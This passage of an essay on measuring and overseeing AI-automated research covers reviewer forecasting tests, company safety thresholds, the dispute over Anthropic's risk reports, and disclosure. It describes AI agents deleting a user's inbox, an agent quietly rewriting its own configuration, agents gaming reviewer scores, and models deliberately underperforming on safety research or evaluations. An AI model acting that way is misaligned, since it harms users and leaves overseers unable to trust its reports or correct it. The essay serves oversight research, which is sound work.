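In the invented laboratory, an observer that had studied only the first batch of reports had losses of 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.7 on the next four. If the next three losses were 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0, the agents might be producing variations on work they had already done. Training costs could keep falling for a while as the staff put those variations to use, so the losses might flatten before progress slowed. If the losses kept rising but training costs stopped falling, one possible explanation would be a shortage of compute for experiments.

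The warning could miss a real plateau, because increasingly elaborate but useless theorems, or reports with more and more random padding, would keep the losses rising. The curve could also flatten just before a breakthrough. In Burtsev's model, improvements run out within one approach to building AI, but a new architecture can make more possible and push R back above 1.

None of these growth models uses novelty or learnability. The nearest evidence comes from plateaus that had already begun when researchers recognised them. Hughes and colleagues inferred AdA's plateau from its test scores, and the number of solved obstacle courses in the original POET levelled off as the system ran out of new courses. It is still unknown whether a flattening loss curve gives useful advance warning.

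The NanoGPT speedrun would be a good project to test it on, because progress was slow from January to August 2025 and then picked up. Researchers could take a model trained only on earlier text, let it learn from the first records, and check whether its losses on later ones flattened before the slow period and rose before the recovery. They would have to compare forecasts based on these losses with a simple forecast that extends the recent trend in record times. The losses could easily match one slow period by luck, so researchers would need to repeat the test on many projects, including some that never slowed down.

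## Using the measurements to oversee automated research

Even if a company knows how fast its agents' research is going, people still have to understand the work well enough to decide whether it should continue. This may get harder over time because, as AISI points out, AI systems shape their successors more as they do more of the work. People could test whether they are keeping up by using the learnability condition, which requires that results become easier to predict for someone who has studied earlier ones.

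### Testing the overseers' predictions

Suppose the invented laboratory appoints twenty of its researchers as reviewers. Every quarter, the staff draw a random sample of experiments that the agents have proposed but not yet run. The reviewers estimate the probability, p, that each change will cut the cost of training the standard model by at least 1%. The agents then run the experiments, and the staff score each forecast with the Brier score:

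(p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the change works and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives a change an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it works and 0.64 if it fails.

To measure the effect of study, the staff pick half the reviewers at random to spend two days reading the previous quarter's reports before they make their forecasts. The other half read them afterwards. Letting people choose would spoil the comparison, because the keenest readers may also be the best forecasters. The figures are invented:

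| Quarter | Score for always forecasting 30% | Reviewers who haven't read the reports | Reviewers who have | Benefit of study | Cut in training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 9% |

In this example, 30% of the changes work in every quarter. By the fourth quarter, reviewers who have read everything predict no better than someone who reads no reports and gives every change a 30% chance of working. Meanwhile, the agents' savings have more than doubled, so informed oversight is failing while capability rises. An acceleration factor would show only the rise in capability.

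Study could also stop helping because the outcomes have become more random. To check, the staff can train a language model on the same reports and have it make the same forecasts. If study helps the model but not the people, the reports contain information that people aren't absorbing. If study helps neither, the staff should repeat some experiments to see how much the results vary by chance. Reviewers who already know the field well might also gain nothing from study, but they would score well with or without it.

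One quarter's figures could easily be luck. If the difference between the two groups' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across experiments, the staff need about 125 experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.05.

The choice of what reviewers predict matters as much as their accuracy. A reviewer who can forecast training costs may be unable to predict whether a change will make the next model more likely to cheat on tests, which overseers also need to know. The staff could also ask reviewers what would happen if the agents left out one part of a method, since knowing how often the agents succeed isn't enough to answer that. The staff should never reward the agents for the reviewers' scores, because the agents could raise those scores most easily by proposing dull experiments with predictable results.

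A harder problem is that the reviewers may have little skill to begin with. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two research ideas would work better. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, while a specially trained model was right 64.4% of the time. Experts who had studied one laboratory's work closely might do better. If they didn't, the test would have no skill to track, and the laboratory would have learned that its reviewers' approval of a proposal had always been worth little.

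### What people have learned from chess and Go programs

People can learn from systems that outperform them, at least in board games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for new chess concepts in the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They kept concepts that were more typical of its games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. The second requirement is a learnability test with a model as the observer.

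Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. The sample was very small, though, and some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

The evidence from Go covers far more people. Hughes and colleagues claim that people can learn from AlphaGo, citing a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues. The study used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed human players, professionals played better moves and more moves that nobody had played before. Other changes in how professionals train could explain part of this. And because a program rated the moves, copying a program's usual openings would count as an improvement.

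Learning from AI systems is harder in AI research than in these games. The rules of Go never change, every player can see the whole board, and a student can check a move against a program in seconds, whereas a training technique may take weeks to test and may stop working on a larger model. The grandmasters also had a research team to pick out a few teachable ideas, while reviewers in an automated laboratory might face thousands of reports a month. People can also learn from a system without being able to supervise it. The professionals who improved still couldn't beat the programs, and they couldn't always have told a brilliant move from a mistake.

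### Whether novelty makes oversight impossible

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-ended systems are inherently hard to oversee. Under the novelty condition, there are always later results that are harder to predict from what is known today, so nobody can tell today which later results will be dangerous. An agent might make harmless discoveries for a year and then find a way to make a dangerous pathogen. If a system has a fixed reward, by contrast, people can at least expect it to do more of whatever earns the reward.

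Sheth and colleagues conclude that an assessment of safety can expire. In simplified notation, a reviewer who has studied the results up to time t estimates the risk of a later result, X_T, as:

R(t, T) = E[harm from X_T, given what the reviewer knows at t]

The reviewer considers a result acceptable if this is no more than a limit, ε. The assessment fails if one result is within the limit but a later one exceeds it.

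As written, this definition leaves out the worst case, in which every estimate stays below the limit but the actual harm exceeds it. Both estimates use what the reviewer knows at time t, so in the cases it covers, the reviewer could already have seen that the later result was too risky.

Unpredictable results also aren't necessarily dangerous. A chess player can't predict a much stronger program's next move but can confidently predict that it will win. Similarly, reviewers might have no idea what training method the agents will find next and still be confident that it won't affect anything outside a secure test environment. They need to predict whether a result will cause harm, which they can sometimes do without predicting the result itself.

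Hughes and colleagues had already partly answered this in 2024. The novelty condition describes an observer who has stopped learning, but real overseers can keep studying. If people can't learn from a system's results, the system isn't open-ended for them, however inventive it may seem to another AI system. Hughes and colleagues expect that a superhuman system with a better memory might find its own work open-ended after people no longer could, so they say human observers must come first where safety is concerned.

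This helps define the goal but doesn't keep anyone safe. A system that becomes incomprehensible to people no longer counts as open-ended, but it keeps working. People can also fall behind while they are still learning. In the earlier table of invented losses, every extra month of study helped, yet the loss on the next batch for an observer who had read everything still rose from 2.0 to 2.3. That loss matters to overseers who have to approve an experiment before it runs, so Sheth and colleagues' worry applies even when both conditions hold.

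Their real examples are simpler and don't involve discoveries too novel for people to follow. An agent built with the software OpenClaw had instructions to ask before acting on its user's email. When its working memory filled up, it lost that instruction and began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both show that an approval can go out of date when a system changes its own instructions, so the invented laboratory should repeat its safety checks after every such change.

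### Thresholds that trigger action

AI companies have policies that tie certain actions to measurements. A useful threshold specifies what to measure, the level that triggers action, and what the company will then do. For instance, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

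The table compares this policy with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in its February 2025 version and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose threshold Cotra paraphrases:

| Policy | Threshold | What the company has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause | Pace of progress and the reasons for it |
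| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Research ability or pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, first level, February 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Pace of progress and the reasons for it |
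| Google DeepMind, second level, February 2025 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Automation and its cost |

Companies revise these policies often, so an assessment should state which version it used. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July.

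The thresholds also measure different things, so companies at the same stage could cross them at different times. A company would probably cross a threshold based on uplift first, because in Cotra's simple model, researchers' work has to speed up at least fourfold before AI doubles the pace of progress.

Even Anthropic's fairly precise wording can be read in at least two ways. If total progress only has to double, with AI as the main cause, the threshold is a factor of 2. If AI alone has to double progress, and it accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the total has to reach a factor of 2.25, because 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2.

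Uncertainty in the measurement matters at least as much. METR's main estimate for October was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat this as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 40%. A company that acts only when its best estimate passes 2 would not have acted yet, while one that acts when there is a one-in-four chance of exceeding 2 would already have started. The second rule is better for early warning, because safeguards take time to prepare and an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a late one.

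### The dispute over Anthropic's August report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it compares its models with its thresholds. METR accepted the conclusion of the February report, but said it would probably have disagreed based on that report's evidence alone. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked a large speed-up before research was fully automated.

The August report did address such a speed-up. Its public version put the factor below 2, but SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still under the threshold.

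The private version revealed more, giving a central estimate just below 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

In November, METR published its outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic wrote in a filing for a planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

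Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but was a poor summary of it, because a factor of 1.2 would also have been below 2 and would have meant something very different. A company can avoid this problem by publishing its estimate and range, which lets readers apply a stricter or looser threshold themselves.

Changing a threshold's definition can also make successive reports hard to compare. In April, Anthropic clarified what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, and said that this didn't significantly change the policy's substance. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the August report's definitions were more detailed than the ones they replaced. More detail is welcome, but when a definition changes, a company should report its result under both the old and the new wording at least once, just as it should run an old judge alongside its replacement.

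The timing of reviews is harder to fix. METR published its review sixteen weeks after the July date it covers. At twice the old pace, a company makes about as much progress in sixteen weeks as it used to in thirty-two. AISI warns that faster progress could also leave too little time to develop and test safeguards.

Measurements tied to a model's public release can come even later, or never. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't plan to release an internal model that seemed stronger than its best public one. Such a model can still speed up research, so companies should assess models when staff start using them.

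### Who should measure, and what they should publish

Company staff have the best data and understand it best, but if they find that the company has crossed a threshold, it may have to slow down or spend more. Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a low figure, but they depend on the company for access. METR's two reviews of the August report show how much the terms of access can vary.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. For the review on automated research, METR also had extensive internal data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose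 any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. That right is valuable because readers otherwise can't tell whether an account is complete or selective.

A model can be a reviewer too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a Claude model's 24-minute review of part of the August report. The model first pointed out its own conflict of interest, then criticised Anthropic for entirely redacting an incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published the criticism. This is a quick way to find omissions before publication, but a Claude model may share the blind spots of the Claude models it is assessing, so it can't replace an outside reviewer.

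Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, along with their conclusions. She thinks this is needed more for now than verifying companies' claims, most of which are too vague to verify. Publication would let other companies try to reproduce the findings and independent scientists form their own views. It would also let readers judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose one that is too friendly.

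The main objection is that the evidence can itself speed up AI, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's assessment. This is a serious concern, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might help its competitors do the same. It is a much better reason to withhold a training method than to withhold an estimate of the speed-up. A company could safely publish:

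- its estimate of the acceleration, with the range, the reference period and the definition of the threshold
- the date on which each internal model became available to most staff
- the share of research that AI leads, and how much time people spend reviewing it
- the reviewers' predictions from a test like the invented laboratory's, including whether study still helps
- the reviewers' terms of access, and a description of each important redaction

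Many of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose could go on the same list. Some of these figures might still help a competitor a little, for example by showing how well a strategy is working. Companies could give governments the sensitive details in confidence and publish the rest, though the public would then have to trust officials to understand the evidence and act on it.

Voluntary disclosure also lets companies stop reporting when the results become embarrassing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the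 United States and abroad.

Others want rules specific to automated research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. A subpoena could retrieve existing evidence, but a standing requirement would also make companies collect it the same way every year, which is necessary for comparisons over time.

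### When a system does less than it can

Every threshold based on a test depends on the system trying its best. But a model that objects to some kind of work might do it badly without saying so. To check for this, the invented laboratory could give its agents matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The agents might, for example, complete 20% of the tasks when staff describe them as capabilities research, but only 12% when staff describe them as safety research.

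If the agents had openly refused some of the tasks, the staff would have known that the score didn't reflect the agents' ability. Without a refusal or a matched set of tasks, 12% would look like the most the agents could do.

A test of dangerous abilities could fail in the same way. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once its agents complete 15% of a set of research tasks. Agents that can complete 20% but hold back during the test might score 12%, and the company would conclude that it still had time before it needed them. Agents could also hold back on safety research while doing capabilities research at full speed, and a single figure for the company's overall pace would not show the difference.

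Matched tasks are a good way to detect this, because changing the stated purpose shouldn't affect what a model can do. But they only work for differences that somebody thinks to test, and a model that held back equally under both descriptions would show no gap. Evaluators should also compare test results with ordinary work. If agents regularly fix a certain kind of fault for the company's engineers but fail to fix it in an evaluation, the evaluation is probably underestimating them.

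The reviewers' forecasts could also help the staff decide which logs to read first. Reviewers who have studied what the agents can do would expect them to succeed at many safety experiments, so if unexpected failures were concentrated in that area, the staff could start with those logs.
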